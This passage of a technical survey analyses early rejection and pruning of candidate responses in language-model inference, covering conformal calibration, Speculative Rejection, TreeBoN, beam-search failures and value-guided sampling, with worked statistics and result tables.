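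The 90% is an average over prompts. Suppose 80% of prompts are easy, with gaps below 1, and 20% are hard, with gaps spread evenly from 1 to 9. A margin of about 5 covers all the easy prompts and half of the hard ones, which is 90% overall. A user who sends only hard prompts loses the best response half the time, and on one particular prompt the filter might discard it in every batch. The easy prompts get a much wider margin than they need. If the system can recognise hard prompts in advance, a designer can calibrate each group separately, which guarantees 90% within each group but not for each prompt.

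The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets of 99 prompts. Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023, *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*). With 99 prompts and no ties, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a designer could easily get a margin that covers 86% or 94% of new prompts. With 999 prompts, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

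Exchangeability fails if the new prompts differ from the old ones, or if the designer changes the language model, either scorer, or N. A larger batch, for example, tends to have a higher top P score, which widens the gap. Calibration also requires many full evaluations, such as 9,900 for 99 prompts with 100 responses each.

A designer can calibrate a rank in the same way, by recording where P ranks the best response on each prompt and using the 90th smallest rank as the number of responses to keep. *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) tabulates such ranks for normal scores. In the normal model with N = 100, the best response survives 90% of the time if the filter keeps about 45 responses at ρ = 0.5 or about 13 at ρ = 0.8. The guarantee also holds for a poor scorer, but the filter then saves few full evaluations.

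### Conformal methods for search

Qian and colleagues' method is close to this recipe, though it protects a valid continuation, not necessarily the best one. They run a search without their filter on calibration tasks, then use a checker to find which candidates led to a correct solution. At each decision, they record how far the best-scoring valid candidate fell below the top score. The largest gap becomes the task's calibration score, so a single margin covers every decision in that search.

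One example is the game of making 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. The scorer rates three possible first steps at 82, 80 and 76, but only the step rated 76 leads to a solution: 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. Keeping only the top two steps discards it, while keeping every step within a set margin of the top score retains it if the margin is at least 6.

With a 95% target, the method reduced model requests by a modest 6% to 9% on average across three kinds of task and five search methods. Average task performance rose by 1.1 points at the smallest budget and 0.2 at the largest. The guarantee covers only the path the original search would have taken. Once the filter removes candidates, the search may use its budget elsewhere and reach decisions that the calibration runs did not include.

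Deutschmann and colleagues apply conformal prediction to beam search, using the model's own probability as the score. The target is the one correct sequence, such as the product of a chemical reaction. Their simpler method runs an ordinary beam search and then keeps a calibrated subset of the results, so it cannot recover a sequence that the search has already dropped. On chemical reactions, a beam of five contained the correct product for 64% of inputs, so a target of 95% coverage on those inputs gave only 61% coverage overall.

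The second method replaces the fixed beam width with a calibrated threshold at every step and keeps all continuations above it. A designer can choose the coverage in advance, but each step adds some risk. If α is the error rate allowed at each step, the guaranteed coverage after L steps is (1 − α)^L. With 99% coverage per step, the guarantee falls to about 61% after 50 steps.

*CoVeR* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises this decay and notes that using one threshold for all tokens tends to exclude rare but correct sequences. As in the example of easy and hard prompts, common cases dominate the average and most of the errors fall on rare ones. The method groups tokens with similar score distributions and learns a separate threshold for each group. Tokens with too few calibration examples share a common threshold, because there is not enough data to estimate one for each.

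## Experiments on rejecting unfinished responses early

Researchers have tested early rejection on chat prompts, mathematics problems and images. They mostly report how good the returned response was and how much compute it took. A system can do well on both measures and still often discard the best candidate.

### Speculative Rejection

Sun and colleagues designed Speculative Rejection around the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). While a language model writes, the GPU stores intermediate results for every token so far, so a batch of responses takes up more memory as it grows. Best-of-N needs a batch small enough to fit when every response is at full length, which leaves most of the memory empty at the start. Speculative Rejection fills that space with extra responses and drops some of them whenever memory runs short:

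1. Start as many responses as the memory allows, possibly thousands.
2. Generate tokens for all of them until the memory is nearly full.
3. Run the reward model on every response. Finished responses get their final score and unfinished ones get a partial reward.
4. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction α.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every remaining response is finished, then return the one with the highest reward.

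The cutoff is relative to the other responses in the batch, so it works whether a prompt's rewards are generally high or low.

The memory limit determines when the cuts happen. Suppose the memory holds 240,000 tokens, responses run to 960 tokens and α is 0.5. A batch of 4,000 then shrinks like this:

| Tokens per response at the cut | Responses before | Responses after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
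| 120 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 240 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 480 | 500 | 250 |

Each cut frees enough memory for the remaining responses to double in length. Best-of-N could also finish 250 responses in this memory, but it would start with only 250. Speculative Rejection selects its 250 from 4,000 but generates three times as many tokens.

The procedure discards three-quarters of the responses by an eighth of their full length, when the partial reward is based on little text. The risk of losing the best response is smaller than this suggests, because each cut keeps half of a large batch. Under the √(τ/L) model, a partial reward after 60 of 960 tokens has a correlation of 0.25 with the final reward. If scores are normally distributed, that correlation would keep the best of 4,000 responses in the top half about 82% of the time.

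A smaller α drops only the clearly weak responses in each round. Sun and colleagues found that this gives a higher final reward but takes slightly longer, partly because the reward model runs more often.

### One GPU against 16 or more

The main experiments on Speculative Rejection used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Best-of-N could fit 120 responses on one GPU, so it would need 16 GPUs for 1,920 responses and 32 for 3,840. With Llama-3-8B writing the responses and RM-Mistral-7B scoring them, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N would need 16 to 32 GPUs to match in similar time. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses are shorter and so go through fewer rounds of rejection.

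The exact ratio may depend partly on software, because Best-of-N ran on a standard library while Speculative Rejection had its own efficient implementation. In a related test, Sun and colleagues attribute part of an unexpectedly large speedup to an inefficiency in that library.

A high reward also doesn't show that the method kept the best response. A batch of 4,000 contains about 33 responses from the top 1/120 of the distribution, and any one of them would typically match best-of-120. The method could therefore discard the best response and many of the runners-up and still score very well in this comparison.

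Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the returned responses with those from best-of-120. This test used a different reward model, ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, and α = 0.5. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

| Model | Best-of-1,920 | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.2 | 76.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.6 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
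| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.9 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 62.9 | 66.2 |

The paper gives no error bars, but with 100 prompts the standard error should be about 5 points. Speculative Rejection did worse than the large best-of-N batches on Mistral-7B and much better on Llama-3-8B. A larger starting batch is unlikely to explain the Llama-3-8B result, since doubling N from 1,920 to 3,840 brought no improvement there. Perhaps repeated scoring favours responses that are good from the beginning, and GPT-4-Turbo prefers those. If so, early rejection saves compute and also changes which kind of response wins.

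The paper's figure of 85.5% fewer tokens comes from a single prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses, and the reward model scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the best final score had a partial reward of 2.92. Dropping everything below 2.92 would have kept that response and saved 85.5% of the tokens. But finding that threshold required finishing all 1,000 responses, so the figure is the most that rejecting responses at 256 tokens could have saved on this prompt without losing the best one.

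A saving that large also requires long responses. If nearly all ran past 256 tokens, they must have averaged at least 1,770. With 512-token responses, a cut at 256 saves at most half.

### Cutting inside a reasoning step

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, the source of the exponential bound in the previous section, tests early rejection in beam search on math problems. The standard search completes a reasoning step in each of N beams, scores the steps with the PRM, keeps the best quarter, and samples four continuations of each. The early-rejection version runs the PRM after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each step and completes only the best-scoring quarter.

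"Final reward" in this paper means the score at the end of the current step, which may be one line of a long solution. The correlation between partial and final reward was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Under the paper's √(τ/L) model, a correlation of 0.78 means that the PRM is already scoring 61% of the step. The high correlations may therefore be due in large part to short steps, and they don't show that a partial reward predicts whether the whole solution will be correct.

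The experiments used two language models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which are small by current standards. The paper reports that early rejection needed 1.4 to 9 times fewer operations with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 1.5 to 4 times fewer with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without loss of accuracy. Its detailed results are more mixed. Here is the accuracy (%) with the larger PRM:

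| Model and benchmark | Beams | Standard search | Cut at 32 | Cut at 64 | Cut at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SAT-MATH | 4 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 34.6 |
| Llama, SAT-MATH | 64 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 4 | 46.2 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 64 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen, SAT-MATH | 4 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| Qwen, SAT-MATH | 64 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
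| Qwen, MATH-500 | 4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 64 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.1 |

For Llama on SAT-MATH with this PRM, early rejection was less accurate than standard search at every prefix length and beam count. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, early rejection at 32 tokens solved one or two fewer problems than standard search in all ten configurations.

The largest savings often came with the largest losses. For Llama on MATH-500 with a cut at 64 tokens, four beams used 3.4 times fewer operations but lost 4.2 points of accuracy. With 64 beams, the loss was only 0.3 points, but the search used only 1.1 times fewer operations. Searches with fewer beams may lose more accuracy because the filter is more likely to discard the best beam. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.78, the best beam survives a little over 60% of the time when the filter keeps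 one of four, and about 94% of the time when it keeps 16 of 64.

Qwen often became more accurate with early rejection. The paper attributes this to freed places in the beam, but both versions of the search keep the same number of beams. If the end-of-step score always ranked the beams that lead to correct answers highest, a filter that approximates it could not improve accuracy. So the end-of-step score probably sometimes ranks beams that lead to wrong answers too high, and early rejection probably avoided some of those mistakes.

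### The case against partial rewards

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TreeBoN* that ordinary reward models are too erratic on unfinished text to guide pruning. They rescored responses after every sentence. One response, which explained how to estimate a variance, lost 6.1 points when it introduced a formula and gained 4.1 when it began to define the symbols. Cutting the response just after it introduced the formula would have penalised it for stopping there. They also took many responses to one prompt, cut each at a third of its length, and found barely any correlation between partial and final rewards. Moving the cut back to the end of a complete phrase hardly helped.

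TreeBoN combines a search tree with a different partial score. It generates N openings, keeps the best quarter, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until the responses reach full length. An ordinary reward model then chooses among the finished responses. TreeBoN generates the same total number of tokens as best-of-N.

The partial score comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without training a separate reward model. For each token, the scorer takes the log of the ratio between the fine-tuned model's probability and the original model's. In DPO's theory, the sum of these terms is proportional to the rise in value since the start of the response, where value is a softened maximum over possible endings. All responses to a prompt start from the same value, so ranking prefixes by this sum ranks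 them by value. TreeBoN departs from the theory by dividing each token's term by the token's position, which gives earlier tokens more weight.

Qiu and colleagues compared three methods on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts, with three runs each and a token budget close to that of 16 complete responses. One was an earlier version of Speculative Rejection that makes a single cut. Another was Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), which writes a short segment, scores the response so far, and either accepts the segment or discards it and tries again. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those from best-of-16:

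| Method | Win rate, up to 192 tokens | Win rate, up to 384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative Rejection, one cut | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| CARDS | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| TreeBoN | 63.2% | 55.2% |

The Speculative Rejection result is weaker evidence than it seems. This version started 19 responses and dropped 30% of them partway, so even perfect pruning could only have improved best-of-16 to best-of-19. The best of 19 responses scores higher than the best of 16 others with probability 19/35, or 54%. Disagreements between GPT-4 and the reward model would bring the expected win rate closer to 50%. The standard error is 2.9 points, so the experiment could hardly distinguish perfect pruning from useless pruning. It also doesn't test the later method, which starts far more responses than it finishes.

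A more informative experiment kept the tree and changed only the partial score. Here N was 128, and the opponent was best-of-128 with the ordinary reward model:

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| Tree with weighted DPO score | 63.6% | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| No tree, final choice by unweighted DPO score | 64.9% | 51.3% | 39.3% |

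At 384 tokens, the tree had a clear advantage only with the DPO score, which supports the claim that the ordinary reward model was the weak point. At 192 tokens, choosing among finished responses with a DPO score did as well as the whole tree. That part of the gain may mean only that GPT-4's judgments match what the DPO score rewards. At 768 tokens, the tree's advantage disappeared, although it still won 58.2% of comparisons with a different DPO model.

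### Why the correlations differ

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, since it found a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Its blocks were 32 tokens long and its responses stopped at 128 tokens, so these measurements come a quarter and three-quarters of the way through. The √(τ/L) model gives a baseline for comparison:

| Measurement | Share of the response read | Measured correlation | √(τ/L) |
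|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, first block | 25% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, third block | 75% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Qiu and colleagues, one prompt | 33% | near zero | 0.58 |

Much of the rise from 0.51 to 0.97 is expected because the two scores share more and more text. The correlation also allows many ranking errors. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports that Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of responses the partial reward puts in the right order, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. This means that about 29% of pairs were in the wrong order after the first block and 8% after the third.

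The near-zero correlation is harder to explain by length, since a third of the response should be more informative than a quarter. The task is a more likely cause. The prompts in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* came from a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation, where the first sentence often determines whether the model refuses a harmful request. The bank-account prompt that Sun and colleagues used is similar. When a prompt asks for an explanation, most responses may start similarly and differ only later.

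Sun and colleagues measured the correlation separately for 100 prompts and found it generally positive, but they expect it to vary from prompt to prompt. If *Adaptive Blockwise Search* pooled its 50 prompts, agreement about which prompts get high rewards would have raised its figures, as it did for Landesberg's judge.

The reward models also differed in size. Qiu and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters, while *Adaptive Blockwise Search* used one with 0.3 billion, so size alone doesn't make a scorer better on prefixes. Where the response is cut also matters, as the variance example shows. All these factors changed together between the experiments, so the data cannot separate their effects.

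*Adaptive Blockwise Search* also shows that a method can discard nearly all candidates early, using a mediocre score, and still do well. One version samples 64 openings of 32 tokens and keeps one. It then samples 32, 16 and 8 continuations for the remaining blocks, keeping one each time. At a correlation of 0.51, the first cut would usually discard the opening that leads to the best of the 64 responses. Yet with Llama-3.1-8B on the harmlessness prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this method's responses to the base model's 81% of the time, compared with 69% for best-of-30, which generates the same number of tokens.

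The method compensates for the responses it discards by sampling new continuations of the opening it kept. In the same experiments, the variance of the reward among sampled continuations fell by nearly half from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth. Selecting among samples therefore matters most in the opening, and a schedule that drew most of its samples for the last block did worse. Speculative Rejection can't compensate in this way because it never replaces the responses it drops.

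### Training the scorer on prefixes

Reward models may fail on prefixes because their training data contains only finished responses. They can be trained on prefixes too, for example by labeling the opening of the preferred response as better than the opening of the rejected one, but Rashid and colleagues prove that this can still give the best response's opening too low a score.

The proof uses four responses. A is the best, B is second, and C and D are worse but share A's opening. The training data contains three comparisons: A beats B, B beats C, and B beats D. A's opening therefore wins once against B's opening and loses twice. A fully trained Bradley–Terry model gives A's opening a 1/3 chance of being preferred, which puts its score 0.69 below that of B's opening, so a filter that keeps one opening would discard A.

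Training toward the average final reward has the weakness described earlier for value models. An opening that always leads to a reward of 4 scores higher than one that is equally likely to lead to 6 or −6.

Rashid and colleagues instead train their reward model, FaRMA, to score each prefix by its best available continuation, the consistent target described earlier. They alternate this with ordinary training on pairs of finished responses. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, every prefix of the best response would score at least as high as any other prefix, so only a tie could cause a wrongful discard. But the language model may almost never write the highest-scoring continuation, so FaRMA's target is a poor fit for Speculative Rejection, where each prefix gets only one random continuation. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the expected final score,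 which suits their method better. Nikulkov's experiments give this some support, since similar training made reward models much more accurate on half-finished responses.

Rashid and colleagues tested their scorer on summaries and dialogue, with a separate reward model measuring the results. The table gives the average reward, with standard errors between 0.13 and 0.19:

| Scorer or method | Summaries | Dialogue |
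|---|---|---|
| Trained on finished responses | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Trained on prefixes | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Trained toward the average | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 1.92 |

FaRMA did best on summaries, but on dialogue its lead over ordinary prefix training is within the noise. The methods in the first four rows all use the score to adjust next-token probabilities, and none drops whole responses. The results therefore show how well each scorer guides writing and give only indirect evidence about pruning.

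CARDS discards text, and a side effect is that its responses to the same prompt are nearly the same. Rashid and colleagues generated ten dialogue responses per prompt and measured their overlap with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.29 for the base model and 0.86 for CARDS, so a full evaluator gains little from choosing among the ten CARDS responses.

### Finishing the candidates that a filter would drop

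To measure survival directly, an experimenter has to finish the dropped candidates and check whether any of them would have ranked first. This is convenient to do with image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise, called a seed, and removes the noise in steps. If the procedure is deterministic, the seed and the prompt determine the finished image, so each dropped candidate can be finished in only one way. At each step the model also produces a rough estimate of the finished image, which a reward model can score.

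*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) starts with eight seeds, keeps the best four a quarter of the way through, and the best two at the halfway point. This takes as much computation as 8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 full runs, the same as best-of-4. The reward model, ImageReward, scores both the intermediate estimates and the finished images, so any loss comes from scoring too early.

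They measured that loss as regret against the best of all the initial seeds after full generation. Regret fell as they increased the number of seeds and left the fraction kept at each cut unchanged. This fits the earlier result that a filter which keeps a fixed fraction is more likely to retain the best candidate in a larger batch. But regret can also fall because the top candidates in a larger batch are closer in score, so lower regret doesn't show that the best candidate survives more often.

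The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the pruning lost. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, a single image had an average reward of −0.16 and the best of four had 0.66. If the scores are roughly normal, cutting eight seeds to two at random would give an average of 0.29 (the best of two), and a perfect filter would give 0.97 (the best of eight). Progressive pruning reached 0.83, about 79% of the way from the random result to the perfect one. The same calculation gives 77% for Stable Diffusion XL and 72% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

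Progressive pruning also did slightly better than best-of-4 when annotators judged whether images matched their prompts, with 553 prompts per method. The share of matching images rose from 59.4% to 62.4% for v1.5, from 68.2% to 71.3% for XL, and from 83.1% to 84.1% for 3.5.

Images may be an easy case for early pruning, because the layout that determines whether a picture matches its prompt appears early. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains when quality depends on fine detail, which appears late. The quality of many written responses also depends on what appears late, since a proof, for example, can fail in its last step.

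Guimarães and Perona also saved the intermediate scores of complete runs and used them to simulate other pruning schedules without generating new images. The same procedure works for text. An experimenter can finish every response in a batch, save its partial rewards at each point where pruning could occur, and count how often a pruning rule would have dropped the response with the highest final score.

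## Repeated pruning in step-by-step search

Beam search makes a cut after every step, so the risk of losing the best response accumulates. If a scorer has a 95% chance of keeping the best response at each cut, and the cuts are independent, the response survives ten cuts with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Its chance of surviving 30 cuts is about 21%. For a 95% chance of surviving ten cuts, the scorer would need a 99.5% chance of keeping it at each one.

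### How dependence between cuts changes the total

Real cuts are seldom independent. Suppose each of ten cuts, taken alone, would drop the best response on 5% of prompts. The total depends on how much those prompts overlap:

| Where the losses fall | Survival after ten cuts |
|---|---|
| On the same 5% of prompts at every cut | 95% |
| On a hard 10% of prompts, half the time at each cut | 90% |
| Independently at each cut | 60% |
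| On a different 5% of prompts at each cut | 50% |

Successive partial rewards cover much of the same text, so a response that scores well at one cut usually scores well at the next. Some prompts are also hard for the scorer at every step. Both effects raise the average survival rate, although in the second row the search almost always loses the best response on the hard prompts. Survival falls below 60% if the cuts tend to fail on different prompts, for example when the scorer is inaccurate on the opening of some solutions and the algebra of others.

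Later cuts may also be harder to survive than the first. After one cut, all the rivals come from prefixes that scored well, so a 95% survival rate measured at the first cut may not hold at the fifth. A designer can avoid assuming that the cuts are independent by measuring, at each cut, how often the best response survives given that it survived all the earlier ones. The product of those rates is the overall survival probability, even if the cuts depend on one another.

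### Guided search against repeated sampling

A search on a mathematics problem can discard the best-written solution and still succeed, because any path to the right answer is enough. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied how often beam search discards every such path.

Their search keeps b partial solutions after each step and samples eight continuations of each, so it chooses b from 8b candidates. It ends with b complete solutions, which they compared with b independent samples from the same model. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is correct. The comparison favors the search, which uses roughly eight times as many tokens because it generates eight candidates for every one it keeps.

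The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, both now old. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, which has five levels of difficulty. One scorer was a value model, and the other was a process reward model (PRM) trained to predict whether each step is correct.

Guided search began well ahead and then fell behind. On GSM8K, the PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points with one sample, had lost its lead by 16 samples, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH500, repeated sampling overtook the search guided by the value model at only four samples. The table gives the search's lead in coverage for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points:

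| MATH500 problems | Value model, 1 sample | Value model, 32 samples | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
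| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 samples are largest on the harder problems, where search is supposed to help most. The PRM did worse than the value model at every level, perhaps because of its training data. Yu and colleagues describe that data as noisy, with some step labels missing. They didn't test larger scorers or more training data, either of which might reduce the losses.

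### Valid paths that the search pruned

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial solution valid if it could still lead to the right answer, and tested this by having the model finish it 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH500 and checking for at least one correct ending. They then sorted the failed searches into those where the model had written no valid candidate at some step and those where it had written valid candidates but the scorer had kept none of them.

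In searches guided by the value model, pruning accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problem set. Yu and colleagues expect similar figures for searches guided by the PRM.

The validity test makes errors in both directions. A partial solution with a 5% chance of success would pass the 16-ending test only 56% of the time and the 4-ending test 19% of the time, so the test missed some valid paths. But a path also counts as valid if one ending succeeds by luck, even if the search would probably have failed from there. Keeping the pruned paths would therefore have rescued fewer searches than the percentages suggest.

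Generating more candidates didn't fix the pruning failures. At the first step, as the number of candidates grew to 256, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept rising, but the share for which the scorer kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The same happens with a single cut that keeps a fixed number of candidates from a growing batch. Pruning failures were most common at steps where few of the candidates were valid.

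Choosing candidates almost at random kept a valid path more often than taking the top eight. Yu and colleagues drew candidates with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a higher temperature T makes the draw more even. The value model learns from labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should mostly lie in that range. At T = 10, the highest-scoring candidate is then only about 10% more likely to be drawn than the lowest. This draw beat the strict ranking by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH500 and 11.2 on each of the levels left out of training. The top eight are probably often similar to one another, so when one is wrong the rest tend to be wrong too.

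Finishing each candidate once and ranking by the value model's score for the completed solution helped less on MATH500, with a gain of 1.7 points. The gains on the levels left out of training were 6.0 and 2.5 points. This method requires much more generation than a random draw.

### What coverage rewards

Coverage favours diversity, since a problem counts as solved even if only one of 32 solutions is right. This measure suits theorem proving or programming, where a checker can pick out the correct solution. Without a checker, a system has to choose one answer, and much of the advantage of repeated sampling may disappear.

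*Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares beam search with independent sampling, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of mathematics and science problems. At least one of 32 independent samples was correct for 67.0% of problems, averaged over the four sets. When a PRM chose among 32 samples, accuracy was 52.6%. Beam search with the same PRM and 32 candidates per step reached 52.1%. The two methods were therefore about equally accurate when a scorer had to make the final choice, but beam search used 42% more tokens.

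### A hard case for likelihood scores

Beam search can discard the best response even when the scorer would rank it first given enough samples. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* proves this for a search that uses the language model's own likelihood as the cheap scorer and a reward model that scores only finished responses. The search has no direct access to the language model's probabilities, so it samples N next tokens from each prefix and uses their frequencies as estimates.

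The result depends on the coverage coefficient C, which is 1 divided by the probability of the best next token. If the model writes the best token 2% of the time, C is 50. Here is the hard case with C = 50, N = 150 and an extremely large vocabulary:

1. At the first step, the best token appears about 3 times in 150 samples. The other samples are spread over so many tokens that nearly all are different. Each of those tokens appears once, which gives it an estimated probability of 0.67%, far above its true one.
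2. At the second step, the best token again has a 2% chance. The estimated probability of the best path is about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
3. Every wrong first token has only two possible continuations, each with probability one half. Each of these paths gets an estimate of about 0.0067 × 0.5 = 0.0033, eight times the estimate for the best path.
4. Each wrong token on the beam contributes two such paths, which is enough to fill every place.

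In general, the best path scores about 1/C² and its rivals about 1/(2N), so the search needs roughly C²/2 samples, or 1,250 here, for the best path to compete. The theorem gives a lower threshold. When C is at least 50 and the beam holds between 2 and N/2 prefixes, the search loses the best response at least half the time if N is at most C²/16, or 156 here. The theorem also requires a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which is more than 6 million tokens when C is 50. No ordinary language model has a vocabulary that large, but the number is plausible if each unit of the search is a whole reasoning step.

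The paper's remedy, confidence-filtered beam search, drops any token whose sampled frequency is below a threshold before ranking the rest. For a two-token response, the threshold is half the true probability of the best token, or 1% in the example. With 150 samples, a token must appear at least twice to pass. The best token does so about 80% of the time at each step, so the best path passes both filters about 65% of the time, whereas it would almost never survive without them.

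For responses of a fixed length, the filtered search needs a number of samples nearly proportional to C instead of C². However, the constants are large: even in the most favourable case, the guarantee requires at least 48C × ln(2C) samples, or about 11,000 for C = 50. The two theorems therefore show an advantage for the filter only when C is above about 7,400.

The threshold also depends on the probability of the best token, which nobody knows in advance. A practical version instead uses a fraction of the most frequent token's frequency. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 matrix multiplications, a beam of two prefixes and a fraction of 0.3, filtering used slightly fewer samples and raised accuracy from 37.2% to 38.8%, a gain within sampling error. Widening the beam to eight prefixes helped much more, raising accuracy to 53.6% without any filter. The best filter added only 1.4 points at that width.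 A fraction of 0.9 cut accuracy to about 30% at every width because it removed too many useful continuations.

### The prefix condition

The filter corrects for sampling noise, but not for a scorer that ranks the wrong path higher. Its guarantee assumes "prefix competitiveness", which means that at every length the best response's prefix is more probable than any other prefix, by a factor that grows with length. Stahlberg and Byrne found cases where the most probable translation was empty, which shows how badly this assumption can fail.

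To prove that some such condition is necessary, the paper uses the earlier example of a search with a beam of one, which discards the correct answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. A beam of two would keep both answers once the model had written them, so the example counts against narrow beams as well as likelihood scores.

Even if the best response survives every cut, the reward model still has to choose it. The paper's bound on regret includes the reward model's root-mean-square error multiplied by 2√(C₁ × C₂ × … × C_L), with one coefficient for each of the L tokens. If the language model writes the best token half the time at each of 20 steps, this multiplier is about 2,000. An error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds about 2 to the bound, making it uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. More samples or a wider beam do not reduce this term,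 and the paper constructs cases where a loss of this order is unavoidable.

### Small errors over many steps

A learned value model has errors that more sampling doesn't remove, and they can accumulate over a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for a method that keeps one prefix and samples each next token with probability proportional to the language model's probability times the value of the resulting prefix. With perfect values, the method produces each response with exactly the intended probability, which is the language model's own probability reweighted according to the final reward.

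In the first example, a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response earns a reward only if it contains no c. The value model is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a small fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, the method writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, this raises the average number of a's from 50 to 52.4, about half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters, the shift is nearly five standard deviations, so the responses hardly resemble the intended ones. Measured in standard deviations, the shift grows in proportion to ε√H, where H is the response length. Every response still earns the full reward, so the error changes the mix of responses but not their scores.

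The second example does reduce the reward. The model writes random zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, and the ideal method would write a one 73% of the time. The value model is correct but one step late, so the value of a prefix doesn't yet reflect its last digit. A zero and a one look equally good at every step, so the method writes ones only 50% of the time. It can't go back and change a digit once the value model reflects it.

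### VGB: a random walk that can step back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats the prefixes as a tree and walks through it at random. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it moves to a longer prefix or deletes the last token, according to these weights:

- for each possible next token, the language model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the longer prefix;
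- for deleting the last token, the estimated value of the current prefix.

In the example with delayed values, when the walk moves from a prefix in the middle of a response, it steps back 65% of the time if the last digit is a zero and 41% of the time if it is a one. The walk now uses the late information to remove some of the bad digits.

The walk can reach a finished response only from the prefix one token shorter, and the weight of that connection is the response's probability times its final reward. In the long run, the walk spends time at each finished response in proportion to this weight. If the final reward is exact, errors in the intermediate values therefore don't change these proportions, only how long the walk takes to reach them.

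VGB's main guarantee assumes an exact final reward and intermediate values within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth at every prefix. For a response of H steps, the output then gets as close as desired to the intended distribution after about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps of the walk, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, and repeating it until it stops at a finished one brings the total to about H³. H² and H³ are 100 and 1,000 for a response of ten reasoning steps, and a million and a billion for one generated as 1,000 separate tokens. A variant of the walk reduces the total to about H², which is still far more than the H steps of ordinary generation. In the worst case, VGB is much faster than sampling complete responses and accepting them in proportion to their reward, which can take exponentially many attempts.

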